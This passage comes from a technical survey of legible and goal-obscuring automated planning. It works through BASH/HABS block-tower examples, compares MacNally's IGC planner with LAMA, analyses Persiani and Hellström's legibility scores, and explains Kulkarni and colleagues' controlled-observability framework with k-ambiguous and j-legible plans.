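The shortcut is looser than the original 2010 rule. It treats a plan that merely postpones an observed action as breaking the sequence, even though the plan still contains the sequence under the 2010 rule. But the shortcut avoids the infinite costs that arise when the observed actions are landmarks, which no plan can leave out.

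### BASH and HABS, step by step

The tower example is small enough to calculate exactly. At the start, the H stands on the B, and the A and the S stand on the table. The efficient plans for BASH and HABS each take eight actions, and both begin by putting the H on the table. The BASH plan then puts the S on the H, the A on the S and the B on the A. The HABS plan then puts the B on the S, the A on the B and the H on the A.

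The signalling actor picks up the S first. Every plan for BASH includes this action, so its likelihood under BASH is 1. No efficient plan for HABS includes it. A HABS plan that picks up the S has to put it back, which raises the cost from 8 to 10, so the action's likelihood under HABS is 0.12. With equal priors, the posterior for BASH is 1 / (1 + 0.12), or 0.89.

The table follows the signalling actor and an efficient actor through their first four actions. It gives the posterior for BASH under the 2010 rule, with exact costs and β = 1, and under Masters and Sardina's simplified rule, here with exponential weights. The simplified rule uses only the current state.

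| Step | Signalling actor | 2010 rule | Current state | Efficient actor | 2010 rule | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | picks up S | 0.89 | 0.50 | lifts H off B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | puts S on H | 0.98 | 0.50 | puts H on table | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | picks up A | 0.98 | 0.50 | picks up S | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | puts A on S | 1.00 | 0.50 | puts S on H | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For an observer who uses the 2010 rule, the signalling actor passes the 0.75 mark after one action and the efficient actor after three. The average distance from certainty over the four steps is 0.05 for the signalling actor and 0.40 for the efficient actor, so signalling scores clearly better on the utility.

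MacNally and colleagues continue their illustration until ASH stands on top of the B. All four blocks are then in one tower, and the only possible action is to lift the A off again. If the actor assumes that the observer is still not convinced, it puts the A back on the S, and it can repeat this indefinitely. MacNally and colleagues compare the repetition to the adult knocking into the cupboard. In the model, though, the repetition barely changes the posterior, which falls from 0.9996 to 0.997 when the actor lifts the A and returns to 0.9996 when it puts the A back. The actor repeats these actions because they keep the observer's belief high and carry no penalty.

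Stopping the loop to pursue the goal is worse for the observer's belief, because the actor then has to take the tower apart. Under the 2010 rule, the posterior falls to 0.98 when the A reaches the table, to 0.88 when the hand lifts the S, and to 0.50 when the S is back on the table. At that point the posterior no longer reflects the message at all, although a person who had watched the whole sequence would presumably remember it.

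The columns for the current-state rule show a more basic problem, which is that an observer who uses that rule learns nothing from the signal at any step. The 2010 rule allows for missed observations, so the observed actions only have to appear somewhere in a plan, in the right order. The four signalling actions are steps three to six of the efficient plan for BASH. The rule therefore gives the signal the same cost as an efficient plan in which the observer missed the first two steps, when the H went to the table.

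But the observer saw every action, and the H is still on the B. Either word now takes 16 actions in total, counting those the actor has taken and those it still needs. The signal is an equally long detour for either goal, so the two goals tie under the current-state rule.

A person might still guess BASH, simply because the blocks now spell ASH. Neither rule can read, so neither captures that guess.

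### IGC against an ordinary planner

MacNally and colleagues compared IGC with LAMA, which won the 2008 planning competition's track for planners that need not find optimal plans. LAMA plans for the true goal without accounting for an observer. If it revealed its goal as quickly as IGC, there would be little reason to plan for the observer.

The test covered 184 problems in nine domains. Two involved navigating a grid, one with obstacles and one without. A third was a simplified version of the board game Ticket to Ride, in which the actor connects places on a map. In Blocks Words the actor builds towers that spell words, in Logistics it moves packages by truck and aeroplane, and in Rover it collects samples on a planet's surface. The remaining three came from handwritten plan libraries: Campus covers a student's activities, Kitchen covers household tasks, and Intrusion Detection covers attacks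 on servers.

Each planner acted in a simulation until the simulated observer met the condition for a conveyed goal. The table gives the average ratio of IGC's action count to LAMA's. A value below 1 means IGC conveyed the goal in fewer actions.

| Domain | Observer uses 2010 rule | Observer uses 2009 rule | Observer counts landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks Words | 0.565 | 0.813 | 1.028 |
| Grid | 0.523 | 0.523 | 1.000 |
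| Grid with obstacles | 0.649 | 0.649 | 1.000 |
| Ticket to Ride | 0.571 | 0.634 | 0.959 |
| Campus | 0.854 | 0.828 | 1.344 |
| Intrusion Detection | 0.774 | 0.774 | 1.919 |
| Logistics | 0.442 | 0.369 | 1.011 |
| Kitchen | 0.778 | 0.444 | 1.756 |
| Rover | 0.750 | 0.597 | 1.775 |

With the 2010 rule, IGC needed 44% to 85% as many actions as LAMA. IGC was faster on 141 of the 184 problems, LAMA was faster on one, and the rest were ties. The savings were often only a few actions. When IGC was faster, it saved an average of 2.7 actions in Blocks Words and 4.5 in Logistics, with a maximum of 17. Its advantage was statistically significant in five of the nine domains, under a test that counted ties against it.

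The results for the 2009 rule were similar, with IGC faster on 136 problems and LAMA on eight. IGC took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds to choose an action, usually somewhat longer than LAMA took.

These comparisons mostly show that the search works, because IGC plans with an approximation of the 2010 rule, and a simulated observer that applies that rule responds much as IGC predicts. The 2009 rule is related but stricter, and depends on the same plan costs.

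### A plan fitted to the wrong observer

The landmark observer was a harder test because IGC had not planned for it. LAMA was faster on 56 problems and IGC was faster on 30. In Intrusion Detection, IGC needed nearly twice as many actions on average, and LAMA was faster on 17 of the 23 problems. MacNally and colleagues conclude that IGC is "overfitting" to observers that compare plan costs.

They trace the failure partly to the looping behaviour in the BASH example. An observer who counts landmarks counts each one only once, so lifting the A and putting it back uses two actions without raising the count for BASH. Meanwhile, IGC delays other landmarks that would raise it. IGC also tends to avoid actions that many candidate goals require, even when the true goal requires them too, because these actions do little to separate the goals by cost.

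IGC did worst in Rover and in the three domains from plan libraries. These libraries contain few plans, so nearly every useful action is a landmark for some goal, and any detour delays the count. On the grids, where landmarks are scarce, the two planners tied on every problem.

LAMA has an accidental advantage with this observer, because it searches for plans by working through the landmarks of its goal, and the observer counts those landmarks. The advantage does not extend to the other observers. LAMA's pursuit of landmarks rarely conveyed the goal faster to an observer who compared costs.

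MacNally and colleagues did not run a version of IGC that plans for the landmark observer, although they suggest that LAMA's results show its potential. We therefore can't tell how much of IGC's failure came from assuming the wrong observer and how much from landmark observers being hard to inform early. The BASH calculation supports the first explanation, at least for a different pair of rules, because the same four actions make one observer nearly certain of the goal but leave another undecided.

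In a legible planner, the choice of stereotype may therefore matter more than the quality of the search. One response is to plan for more than one observer, as *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) does for robot motion. Its survey of earlier methods lists how the observer infers goals and what information the observer has among the main differences between those methods. If the designer doesn't know which rule fits the observer, the efficient plan is a fairly safe choice in the BASH example because it reaches 0.88 on the third action under both rules in the table.

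### What the design leaves out

IGC's actor does not have to achieve its goal while it signals. When LAMA has conveyed its goal after six actions, those actions have usually also brought it closer to the goal, whereas IGC may have used three actions that it now has to undo. The ratios comparing IGC with LAMA measure how soon the observer recognizes the goal and leave out the extra actions in the longer plan. MacNally and colleagues suggest that the actor could switch to an ordinary planner once the observer has confirmed the goal in some way. However, their observer is passive and never confirms anything, so the actor has to rely on its own prediction of what the observer believes.

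The simulations also assume that the observer sees every action. MacNally and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold even in simple realistic settings, where walls or distance can hide what the actor does. A signal that consists of a single action is especially easy to miss. If the observer looks away while the hand lifts the S, the actor will overestimate what the observer knows.

The actor and the observer also share one model of the domain. Persiani and Hellström identify this as a limitation of both MacNally's planner and a later one by Miura and Zilberstein.

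Every observer in the experiment was a program. Chakraborti and colleagues remark that nearly all work of this kind assumes observers with perfect, even superhuman, rationality. MacNally and colleagues propose a study with human observers that would also vary whether people know that the actor is trying to communicate. That knowledge could change the result considerably, because people who don't expect a signal may dismiss an odd action as a mistake instead of looking for its meaning.

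The model considers only the candidate goals, so it excludes the possibility that the actor is making mistakes or has no goal. Miura and Zilberstein added that possibility in a maze with two destinations. Their legible agent took a detour to show which destination it was not heading for, but moving away from both also made it look more like an agent that acts at random. When they penalised the agent for appearing random, it took a smaller detour.

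## What does legibility cost in ordinary planning domains?

It is unclear how many extra actions IGC's signals require, because its actor can stop before achieving the goal. Persiani and Hellström compare only complete plans for the true goal, so they can count the extra actions that a more legible plan takes. In their method, an existing planner generates a pool of plans and a scoring rule picks one.

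Persiani and Hellström posted the paper to arXiv in October 2026, but they had already presented it at a workshop on planning and robotics in 2021. The programme that Orlandini (2021) sent out in *Call for Participation* lists their talk on 5 August, and the 2021 version has the same results.

### Scoring every step of a plan

The planner first produces k different plans that reach the true goal. For each plan, a goal recogniser computes the observer's posterior after the first action, after the first two, and so on to the end. Each of these openings, called *prefixes*, gets a score for how close the posterior comes to certainty about the true goal. The plan's legibility is the average of these scores. The method then subtracts a penalty for length and keeps the plan with the highest result:

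```
result(plan) = average score of its prefixes − γ × length(plan)
```

The average is higher when a plan reveals its goal early, because the revealing action improves the score of every prefix that includes it. A designer can give early prefixes more weight, but the experiments weight all prefixes equally. The constant γ sets how much an extra action must improve legibility to be worth adding to the plan.

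The recogniser is a relative of Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 rule, but it divides costs where their rule subtracts them:

```
R(G)     = c(G) / c(G, O)
P(O | G) is proportional to exp( R(G) / τ )
```

As before, c(G) is the cost of an optimal plan for G, and c(G, O) is the lowest cost of any plan for G that contains the observed actions. R is 1 if the actions fit an optimal plan, and it falls as they become more wasteful. The same detour lowers R less on a longer task. Two extra steps reduce R to 0.75 on a six-step task, but only to 0.94 on a thirty-step task. The constant τ works like the inverse of β, so a smaller τ makes the observer more confident. Persiani and Hellström do not report the value of τ they used.

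In the small grid with goals A and B, the average posterior for the true goal is higher when the actor reveals that goal earlier. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the actor is heading for A. If it takes its two steps left first, the posterior for A is 0.92 after the first step and 0.98 after each later step, for an average of 0.97. If it goes up four times first, the posterior stays at 0.50 for those four steps and then rises to 0.92 and 0.98, for an average of 0.65 over the same number of steps.

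In the experiments, the score depends on cross-entropy, which here is −log P(true goal). This measure of distance is 0 when the observer is certain of the true goal and 1.39 when four goals seem equally likely. The paper's "legibility gain" is a ratio that compares the chosen plan with an optimal plan. The formula divides the chosen plan's distance by the optimal plan's, but the paper's text describes the reverse, and the reported gains above 1 make sense only if the text is right.

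A gain is therefore a ratio of distances, not of probabilities. If an optimal plan kept the posterior at 0.50 throughout, a gain of 1.54 would correspond to a posterior of 0.64, and a gain of 2.44 to 0.75. When the distances are small, the ratio can become very large. On the grid, going left first instead of last gives a gain of about 17. The grid also shows that the baseline depends on which optimal plan the planner happens to return.

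### A plan is legible in the observer's model

Persiani and Hellström call the actor's estimate of what the observer believes about the actor a *second-order theory of mind*. In their notation, a robot R with goal G aims to make it true that "O thinks that R's goal is G", where O is the observer.

Their example is a scout robot that searches a building for people, such as a laboratory full of toxic gas, while a commander outside follows its position on a map. The robot's sensors detect obstacles and rough ground that the commander's map doesn't show. The robot announces its destination at the start, but its movements are also meant to keep confirming that destination, and it plans as if the commander considers all five rooms possible.

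The robot measures each route's cost on its own map and each route's legibility on its estimate of the commander's map. It chooses a route that crosses some of the obstacles, which has a higher cost but stays away from the other rooms. A lower-cost route around the obstacles could look to the commander like a turn towards another room, since the commander sees no reason for the detour.

A function T translates the actor's planning domain, goals and plans into the observer's version of them. Persiani and Hellström assume that every plan of the actor has exactly one valid translation. This assumption holds for the robot because any route it can take is also possible on an empty map. It would fail if the commander believed in a wall that did not exist and the robot drove through the place where it was supposed to be. Persiani and Hellström leave such cases to other methods, in which the robot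 explains the difference between the two models.

The benchmark uses a much simpler kind of T. It randomly removes some of the plan's actions and details, so the observer knows less than the actor but never believes anything false. For example, the observer might see that a truck has moved but not where it went. (Limited sensors can also be part of the planning problem itself.) None of the test domains has anything like the commander's missing obstacles.

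### What the extra actions bought

Persiani and Hellström tested nine domains with ten problems each. Every problem had four candidate goals, and the true goal was picked at random. They generated pools of 50, 100 and 200 plans and removed between 0% and 80% of the observed detail.

With 200 plans and no length penalty, the chosen plan had an average legibility gain of 1.54 and was 2.09 times as long as the optimal plan. With a penalty of γ = 0.01, the gain was 1.16 and the length was 1.36 times the optimum. With γ = 0.1, the gain was 1.01 and the plans were no longer than optimal ones. These averages do not match any simple mean of the paper's results by domain. Without a penalty, those results average a gain of 1.59 and a length of 2.00 times the optimum when the observer sees everything, and 1.43 and 1.86 over all levels of missing detail.

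The table shows the results by domain for an observer who misses nothing, with a pool of 200 plans.

| Domain | Optimal length | Gain, γ = 0 | Length ratio, γ = 0 | Gain, γ = 0.01 | Length ratio, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 31.3 | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks world | 15.3 | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 28.3 | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 10.6 | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
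| Satellite | 16.6 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Campus | 4.9 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Miconic (a lift) | 24.9 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Grid | 17.2 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 17.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The blocks world and logistics dominate the averages. In the blocks world, the chosen plans had roughly 95 actions when about 15 would have been enough. In logistics, they had about 100 instead of 31. In the other seven domains, the average gain is 1.26 and the average plan length is 1.22 times the optimum.

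Persiani and Hellström attribute the very long plans to loops of actions that can raise legibility indefinitely. Giving every action equal weight in the average encourages such loops. Suppose the posterior is 0.50 after each of the first two actions and 0.95 after every later one. The average is 0.84 for an eight-action plan but 0.93 for a 48-action plan, because the two ambiguous actions are a smaller share of the longer plan. The observer learns the goal at the third action in both cases. Much of the measured gain in the blocks world could therefore come from adding actions after the goal is clear rather than from revealing the goal earlier.

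### Where disclosure is cheap

Disclosure can help only if an efficient plan leaves some doubt about the goal. Efficient plans in the intrusion-detection domain seem to leave little. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, the recogniser identified the hacker's goal in every problem once it had seen 70% of the actions, and it returned no other candidates. Persiani and Hellström write that a longer plan could always increase legibility, but their figures for this domain show no gain when the observer sees everything.

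The actor also needs an informative action that it can take early without much waste. The kitchen and campus domains have many specialised actions, with 29 and 22 action types compared with four in the blocks world. The kitchen goals include preparing breakfast and preparing dinner (*Landmark-Based Plan Recognition*, 2016), and a step used for only one meal immediately distinguishes it from the other. In the campus domain, a gain of 1.32 took only 10% more actions, or about half an action on a five-action plan.

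When a task has several parts, the actor can also reveal its goal without lengthening the plan much, by starting with a part that only the true goal requires. This may explain the result for ferry, where a boat carries cars between places and has only three types of action. A lift that serves several passengers would seem to offer the same freedom, but there a 20% longer plan gained only 8%. With ten problems per domain, the differences could also reflect the particular goals used. Persiani and Hellström consider the gain hard to predict.

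Which domains gain most depends on how much detail the observer misses. With no penalty, the gain in logistics fell from 3.08 to 1.70 when the observer missed 20% of the detail, and to 1.15 at 80%. In intrusion detection, it rose from 1.00 to 1.17 at 60%. The authors hypothesize that actions specific to one goal remain informative when some detail is missing, while actions that serve any goal do not. For example, a theft from an unknown server still looks like theft, but a truck driving to an unknown place could be carrying anything. On the grid, the gain rose only slightly as detail disappeared, from 1.03 to 1.12, while plan length rose from 1.35 to 2.59 times the optimum.

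### The penalty may hide some of the gain

At γ = 0.1, each extra action has to reduce the average distance by 0.1. Complete uncertainty among four goals is a distance of only 1.39, so even perfect disclosure could not justify more than 13 extra actions. At γ = 0.01, the limit is 138. The penalty per action is the same whatever the length of the task, so a designer has to choose γ separately for each domain.

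The reported gains seem to include the penalty. When γ rises from 0 to 0.001 in the blocks world, the average length stays at 6.24 times the optimum, but the gain falls from 2.44 to 1.87. If the method chose the same plans both times, their legibility cannot have changed. The numbers do fit if the paper adds γ times the length to each plan's distance before dividing:

```
without penalty:  D_opt / D_leg                       = 2.44
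with γ = 0.001:   (D_opt + 0.015) / (D_leg + 0.095)   = 1.87
```

D_opt and D_leg are the average distances for the optimal and the legible plan, and the added terms are 0.001 times their lengths of about 15 and 95 actions. The two equations give distances of roughly 0.70 and 0.29. With the same correction at γ = 0.01, the gain is about 2.3, not 1.24, for plans 2.5 times the optimal length. This is a rough estimate from averages, but if it holds, the planner could drop more than half of the actions in its longest plans and lose almost no legibility.

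The gain nearly disappears at γ = 0.1, but this may be partly an artefact for the same reason. In logistics, the penalty would add about 3.1 to both distances, more than twice the distance for a completely uncertain observer. The ratio would then be close to 1 even if one plan were clearly more legible than another of the same length. The plan lengths are easier to interpret, and they show that a strong penalty leaves only plans of nearly optimal length.

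### A finite pool can miss the best plan

The method can only choose from the plans it has generated. Persiani and Hellström use a pool because legibility can rise or fall with the next action, so a search cannot safely discard a plan that starts with low legibility. Persiani (2022), in *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions*, describes the k plans as an approximation, since scoring every possible plan is usually intractable. Scoring even the pool takes a lot of computation. With 200 plans of 15 actions and four goals, the recogniser may have to solve 12,000 planning problems. The paper gives no running times.

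The pools in the test were probably too small to contain the most legible plans. Without a penalty, the average gain rose from 1.31 with 50 plans to 1.43 with 100 and 1.54 with 200, with no sign of levelling off. The length ratio rose from 1.36 to 1.47 and then to 2.09, so increasing the pool from 100 to 200 plans raised length more than legibility.

The planner also does not look for legible plans when it fills the pool. The plans were generated by Katz and Sohrabi's software. *Reshaping Diverse Planning* (Katz and Sohrabi, 2020) defines the basic version of the task so that any k plans count as a solution, regardless of their cost or similarity. The planner solves a problem, rewrites it to forbid the plan it has just found, and solves it again. Katz's documentation of the *Forbid-Iterative (FI) Planner* (2019) lists several versions, some of which guarantee a minimum quality or diversity.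 Persiani and Hellström do not specify which one they ran.

The choice matters because when Katz and Sohrabi's rewriting forbids a plan, it also forbids every plan that takes the same actions in a different order, and these may be the lowest-cost legible plans. On the small grid, all 15 shortest routes to A consist of two steps left and four steps up. If the domain has just one action for each direction, a planner that forbids reorderings would return only one of the 15. If that route goes up first, the method would have to search longer routes for a legible one, even though going left first would have revealed the goal without adding any steps.

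## How can a plan reveal or hide a goal when observers see only part of it?

Most of the planners described so far assume that the observer sees each action as it happens, but real observers often see much less. An eavesdropper on a remote login, for example, may learn only the time between keystrokes, though that can be enough to work out the password. In *controlled-observability planning*, the actor knows what the observer's sensors can and can't distinguish, and chooses a plan that uses those limits to reveal or hide its goal. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati introduced the approach in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, released in 2018 and published in revised form in 2019.

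### What the observer can tell apart

The framework adds a *sensor model* to an ordinary planning problem. This is a function that takes an action and the state it leads to, and returns one observation:

```
O(action, next state) = observation
```

The observation function is many-to-one, so different actions can produce the same observation. Observations are never wrong, but they may leave out details. In the blocks world used for the tests, the observer learns whether the hand picked a block up from the table, put it down, stacked it or unstacked it, but not which block it was. A software log that records the name of a command but not the file it opened has a similar gap.

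The observer knows the domain, the initial state, the sensor model and the candidate goals. It keeps a list of all the states the world could be in, which is its *belief state*. Unlike the goal posterior, the belief state contains no probabilities. After each observation, the observer goes through the states on the list, tries every action that is possible there, and keeps the results that match what it observed:

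```
new belief = { s' : some action a leads from a state in the old belief to s',
                    and O(a, s') = the observation }
```

In the BASH and HABS example, the H starts on the B, and the A and the S stand on the table. If the actor picks up the S, the observer learns only that the hand has lifted a block from the table. That block could be the A or the S, so the observer's belief contains two states. If the actor then stacks the S on the H, the belief grows to four states, because either loose block could now be on the H or on the other loose block. Picking up the S was a strong signal to an observer who saw everything and compared plan costs, but an observer with this partial view cannot distinguish it from picking up the A.

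The efficient plans for both words produce the same eight observations: an unstack and a put-down, then a pick-up and a stack repeated three times. At the end, the observer knows that the blocks form a single tower but not their order, so its belief contains all 24 towers that four blocks can make.

### Counting the goals that remain

A candidate goal remains possible if it holds in at least one state of the observer's final belief. A plan that achieves the true goal is *k-ambiguous* if it leaves at least k candidate goals possible, counting the true one, and *j-legible* if it leaves at most j possible.

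With two candidate words, the efficient plan for BASH is 2-ambiguous, because both words are among the 24 towers. This plan, like any other that at some point has all four blocks on the table, is not 1-legible, because from then on the observer cannot tell the blocks apart.

The order of the actions can affect what an observer can infer, even when it doesn't change the cost. In an example from the 2019 version, a port has to load a sensitive crate onto a ship and also take in new cargo. The observer knows the initial stock, but afterwards learns only that the port has loaded or received something. If the port loads the crate first, the observer can use the known stock to work out which crate it was. If the new cargo arrives first, the loaded crate could be one of the new ones. Both plans contain the same actions and end in the same state.

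Unlike the cost-based observer models, this one doesn't assume that the actor is efficient, so a goal remains possible even if only a very wasteful plan for it fits the observations. The observer also considers which goals may already have been achieved, not which goal the actor is heading for. An observer with perfect sensors would always have exactly one state in its belief, so every plan would be 1-legible unless its final state satisfied several candidate goals. Ambiguity in this framework therefore comes mainly from the sensors, whereas MacNally and colleagues dealt with ambiguity that arises because plans for different goals start alike. Hiding a goal from an observer who sees every action requires other methods.

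### The sugar-and-salt robot

Some actions change what the observer can see. The 2018 version demonstrates this with a Fetch robot that has to put sugar in a cup while a person watches. The other candidate goal is to put salt in the cup. The robot's table holds a labelled salt container and an unlabelled container of sugar, but the person doesn't know what is in the unlabelled one. A second table holds a labelled sugar container.

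To hide its goal, the robot asks the person to stir, which distracts them, then picks up the unlabelled container and pours. Under the sensor model, the person observes only that the robot picked up and poured some ingredient, which could be salt or sugar. To reveal its goal, the robot asks the person to pass the sugar, which gets their attention, then picks up the labelled container and pours. The person now observes the robot picking up and pouring sugar. The first plan is 2-ambiguous and the second is 1-legible. Both have three actions, so hiding the goal here takes no more actions than revealing it.

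The demonstration shows that a physical robot can carry out such plans, but it does not test the observer model, because the researchers wrote the effect of each request into the action descriptions and do not report what the person believed afterwards. Someone who is stirring, for example, might still glance up and see what the robot is holding.

### When the observer already knows the goal

The same approach can hide or reveal the actor's steps when the observer already knows the goal. An *ℓ-diverse plan* hides them by producing observations that fit at least ℓ plans for that goal, all at least a distance d from each other. An *m-similar plan* reveals them by producing observations that fit at least m plans for the goal, with no two more than d apart. One way to measure the distance between two plans is to take all the distinct actions they contain and calculate the fraction that appear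 in only one plan. If two plans contain six distinct actions in total and share three, the distance between them is 0.5.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book that restates the framework, illustrates this with a robot that must fetch one of two medical kits and treat a victim. The observer's location sensor is too coarse to show which cell the robot is in, so the observer must reason from the number of steps. One kit is two steps away by either of two routes, and the other is four steps away by many routes. Choosing the nearer kit makes the robot's path easier to guess.

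The 2018 version says these plans hide or reveal the "next" action, but the observer in this framework receives the observations only after the plan has finished, when there is no next action to predict. The 2019 version refers to the actions in the plan instead. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that an m-similar plan is easy to reconstruct from the observations but not necessarily easy to anticipate. Oddly, because m must be at least 2, a plan that the observer could identify exactly does not count as m-similar.

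### Searching through beliefs

To find a k-ambiguous or j-legible plan, the planner must track both the actual state and the observer's belief. Two routes can lead to the same state but leave different beliefs, as they do at the port. A search that discards every state it has already reached would keep only the first route it found to each state, and might discard the one that leaves the required belief. Treating each combination of state and belief as distinct would avoid this, but the number of combinations can be enormous.

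The algorithm handles this with a counter, Δ. When Δ is 1, it treats two search nodes as duplicates if their actual states are the same. When Δ is 2, it compares the actual state together with one other state from the belief, and so on. It finishes the search for each value of Δ before increasing it, up to the total number of states. Given enough time, it finds a plan if one exists.

For each value of Δ, the algorithm runs a greedy best-first search, which always continues from the node with the lowest heuristic value. It uses one heuristic for hiding the goal and another for revealing it:

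```
hide:    h = d(state, true goal) + d(belief, k−1 decoy goals)
reveal:  h = d(state, true goal) + d(belief, j−1 goals that may remain)
                                 − d(belief, n−j goals to rule out)
```

Here n is the number of candidate goals, and d is the estimated distance to a goal. The 2018 version estimates roughly how many steps the goal would take if the actor could perform several compatible actions at once. For the decoys, it uses the largest of the k−1 estimates, so that the search accounts for the hardest one. Both heuristics guide the actor towards its true goal. The first also guides the observer's belief towards states where the decoy goals hold, while the minus sign in the second moves the belief away from the goals the actor wants to rule out. Persiani and Hellström describe the method as a weighted average of one heuristic per goal. If the planner can't find a plan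 for one set of decoys, it tries another.

The middle term of the second heuristic can make a plan less legible. In an example from the 2018 version, four blocks form a tower that reads B, C, A, D from the top down. The true goal is A on B, and the other candidate goals are B on C and D on C. The shortest plan has six actions and ends by stacking A on B. An observer who knows the initial tower but sees only the types of action can identify every action except the last, and then concludes that A is on B, C or D. Neither of the other candidate goals holds in any of those three states, so the shortest plan is already 1-legible.

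The planner had to leave at most two goals possible, and it returned an eight-action plan that puts B back on C and then stacks A on B. Both goals then hold in the actual state, so even an observer with perfect sensors could not tell which one the actor wanted. The definition of a 2-legible plan allows this, but the plan is longer and less informative than the one an ordinary planner would have found.

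The 3-ambiguous plan for the same problem has 12 actions: the six-action plan, four actions in which the hand twice lifts a block and puts it straight back, and a final pick-up and stack. The final two actions are enough to make all three goals possible. The middle four leave the observer's belief unchanged, so eight actions would have been enough, but a greedy search doesn't guarantee a short plan.

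### Why the problem is so hard

A domain with F facts has up to 2^F states. A belief is a set of states, so there are up to 2^(2^F) beliefs. Ten facts allow up to 1,024 states and about 10^308 beliefs.

Deciding whether a suitable plan exists is *EXPSPACE-complete*. An algorithm can solve it using memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and no problem solvable within that limit is fundamentally harder. Ordinary classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so it needs memory that grows only polynomially.

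Exponential memory is enough because an algorithm can guess a plan one action at a time, storing only the current state, the current belief and a count of the steps so far. The belief is a list of at most 2^F states. The count need not exceed the number of possible state-belief pairs, because a plan that returns to the same pair contains a loop that the actor could skip. Both the belief and the count therefore fit in exponential memory. By Savitch's theorem, replacing the guesses with a systematic search at most squares the memory, which leaves it exponential.

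The proof that the problem is this hard starts from planning without sensors, where an actor doesn't know which of several states it starts in and never receives feedback. The actor needs a single sequence of actions that reaches its goal from all of those states, and earlier work had shown that deciding whether such a sequence exists is EXPSPACE-complete. The proof gives this uncertainty to the observer instead and uses G and "not G" as the two candidate goals. A 1-legible plan for G must leave no state in the observer's belief where G is false, so it has to reach G from every possible starting state, as the plan without sensors did. A fast method for finding legible plans would therefore also be a fast method for planning without sensors.

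### What the tests found

The 2018 version tests the planner on 15 problems in BlocksWorld, 10 in Storage and 10 in Gripper. In Storage, the observer can tell when the actor uses a hoist but not whether it is lifting or dropping a crate. In Gripper, a robot carries objects between rooms, and the observer sees the type of each action but not the robot's exact location. The k-ambiguous plans had to leave at least five goals possible, while the j-legible plans could leave up to three of five. The table gives average times and plan lengths.

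| Domain | Time, k-ambiguous | Length | Time, j-legible | Length | j-legible problems unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 32 s | 9.3 | 204 s | 6.9 | 3 of 15 |
| Storage | 38 s | 7.8 | 14 s | 5.3 | none reported |
| Gripper | 56 s | 6.9 | 383 s | 6.8 | 1 of 10 |

Legible plans took much longer to find in BlocksWorld and Gripper. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati attribute this to the difficulty of conveying a goal without explicit communication. The k-ambiguous plans were longer because they include actions the researchers call "time-wasting". The time needed to find a plan varied widely between problems. For k-ambiguous plans in BlocksWorld, the standard deviation was 82 seconds, more than twice the average.

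When the observer already knew the goal, average times ranged from 88 to 593 seconds for ℓ-diverse plans and from 32 to 350 seconds for m-similar ones, depending on the domain and the distance measure. Two of the ten Storage problems had no solution of either kind.

The tests can't establish that the unsolved problems are "unsolvable", the term used in the 2018 version. The implementation searched only with Δ = 1, so it could miss plans that a larger Δ would find, and it had a 30-minute limit per problem.

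These results don't show how much longer the plans are than necessary, because they include no ordinary planner for comparison. The 2019 version adds an ordinary planner and 50 new problems in each of three domains. In these problems, the k-ambiguous plans had to leave three of five goals possible, and the j-legible plans had to rule out at least one of three.

| Domain | Optimal length | Length, k-ambiguous | Length, j-legible | Time, optimal | Time, k-ambiguous | Time, j-legible |
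|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 1 s | 197 s | 214 s |
| Logistics | 23.7 | 28.6 | 27.3 | 8 s | 206 s | 248 s |
| Driverlog | 11.2 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 2 s | 145 s | 186 s |

Hiding the goal made plans 21% to 28% longer, and revealing it made them 15% to 29% longer. These increases are small compared with those in Persiani and Hellström's blocks-world tests, where plans were about six times the optimal length when extra actions carried no penalty. One likely reason is that, with a fixed threshold, further actions bring no benefit once the plan meets it. Computing time grew far more than plan length, by a factor of about 200 for legible plans in Blocksworld. Some of the computing time for k-ambiguous plans was used to protect against an observer who knows the planner's method.

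The averages leave out 25 of the 150 problems, which the planner did not solve within its 20-minute limit. If those problems were harder than the rest, the true costs are higher. Most of the solved problems needed only Δ = 1, so the restriction in the earlier tests may not have mattered much.

### Only the final belief counts

The framework assumes that the observer receives all the observations after the actor has finished, and it counts the remaining goals only then. A j-legible plan therefore scores no better for revealing its goal early. This fits poorly with an example in the 2018 version, in which a robot can assemble either chairs or tables and the observer sees which type of part it is holding. The robot is supposed to make its goal clear by starting with the seat or the back of a chair, since a table also has legs. But if it starts with the legs and leaves the seat until last, the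 observer has still seen a seat, a back and legs by the end, so the final belief and the score are the same.

The planner looks for plans that someone can interpret once they have the complete record. That would suit an inspector who reads the record the next day, but it would not help two people who meet in a corridor and need to know which side to pass on.

Counting the remaining goals after every action would not be enough to fix this. Early in a plan, often no candidate goal holds in any state in the belief, so the count would be zero. The planner would have to estimate which goals the actor is likely to be pursuing, which would again require assumptions about how actors with different goals behave, such as a preference for low-cost plans. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) adds limited sensors to Miura and Zilberstein's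 observer-aware framework. The extended framework can also represent a goal that changes during the plan.

### One plan for a friend and an adversary

An actor may face friendly and adversarial observers at once. A footballer, for example, may feint to fool an opponent while signalling to a teammate. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, look for a single plan that leaves a friend with few candidate goals to consider and an adversary with many. They call this the *mixed-observer* problem.

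A plan can usefully reveal a goal to a friend while hiding it from an adversary only if the two observers have different sensors and the actor knows both sensor models. Observers who start with the same belief and receive the same observations always end with the same belief. The friend may have better equipment or background knowledge, or may have agreed on a code with the actor.

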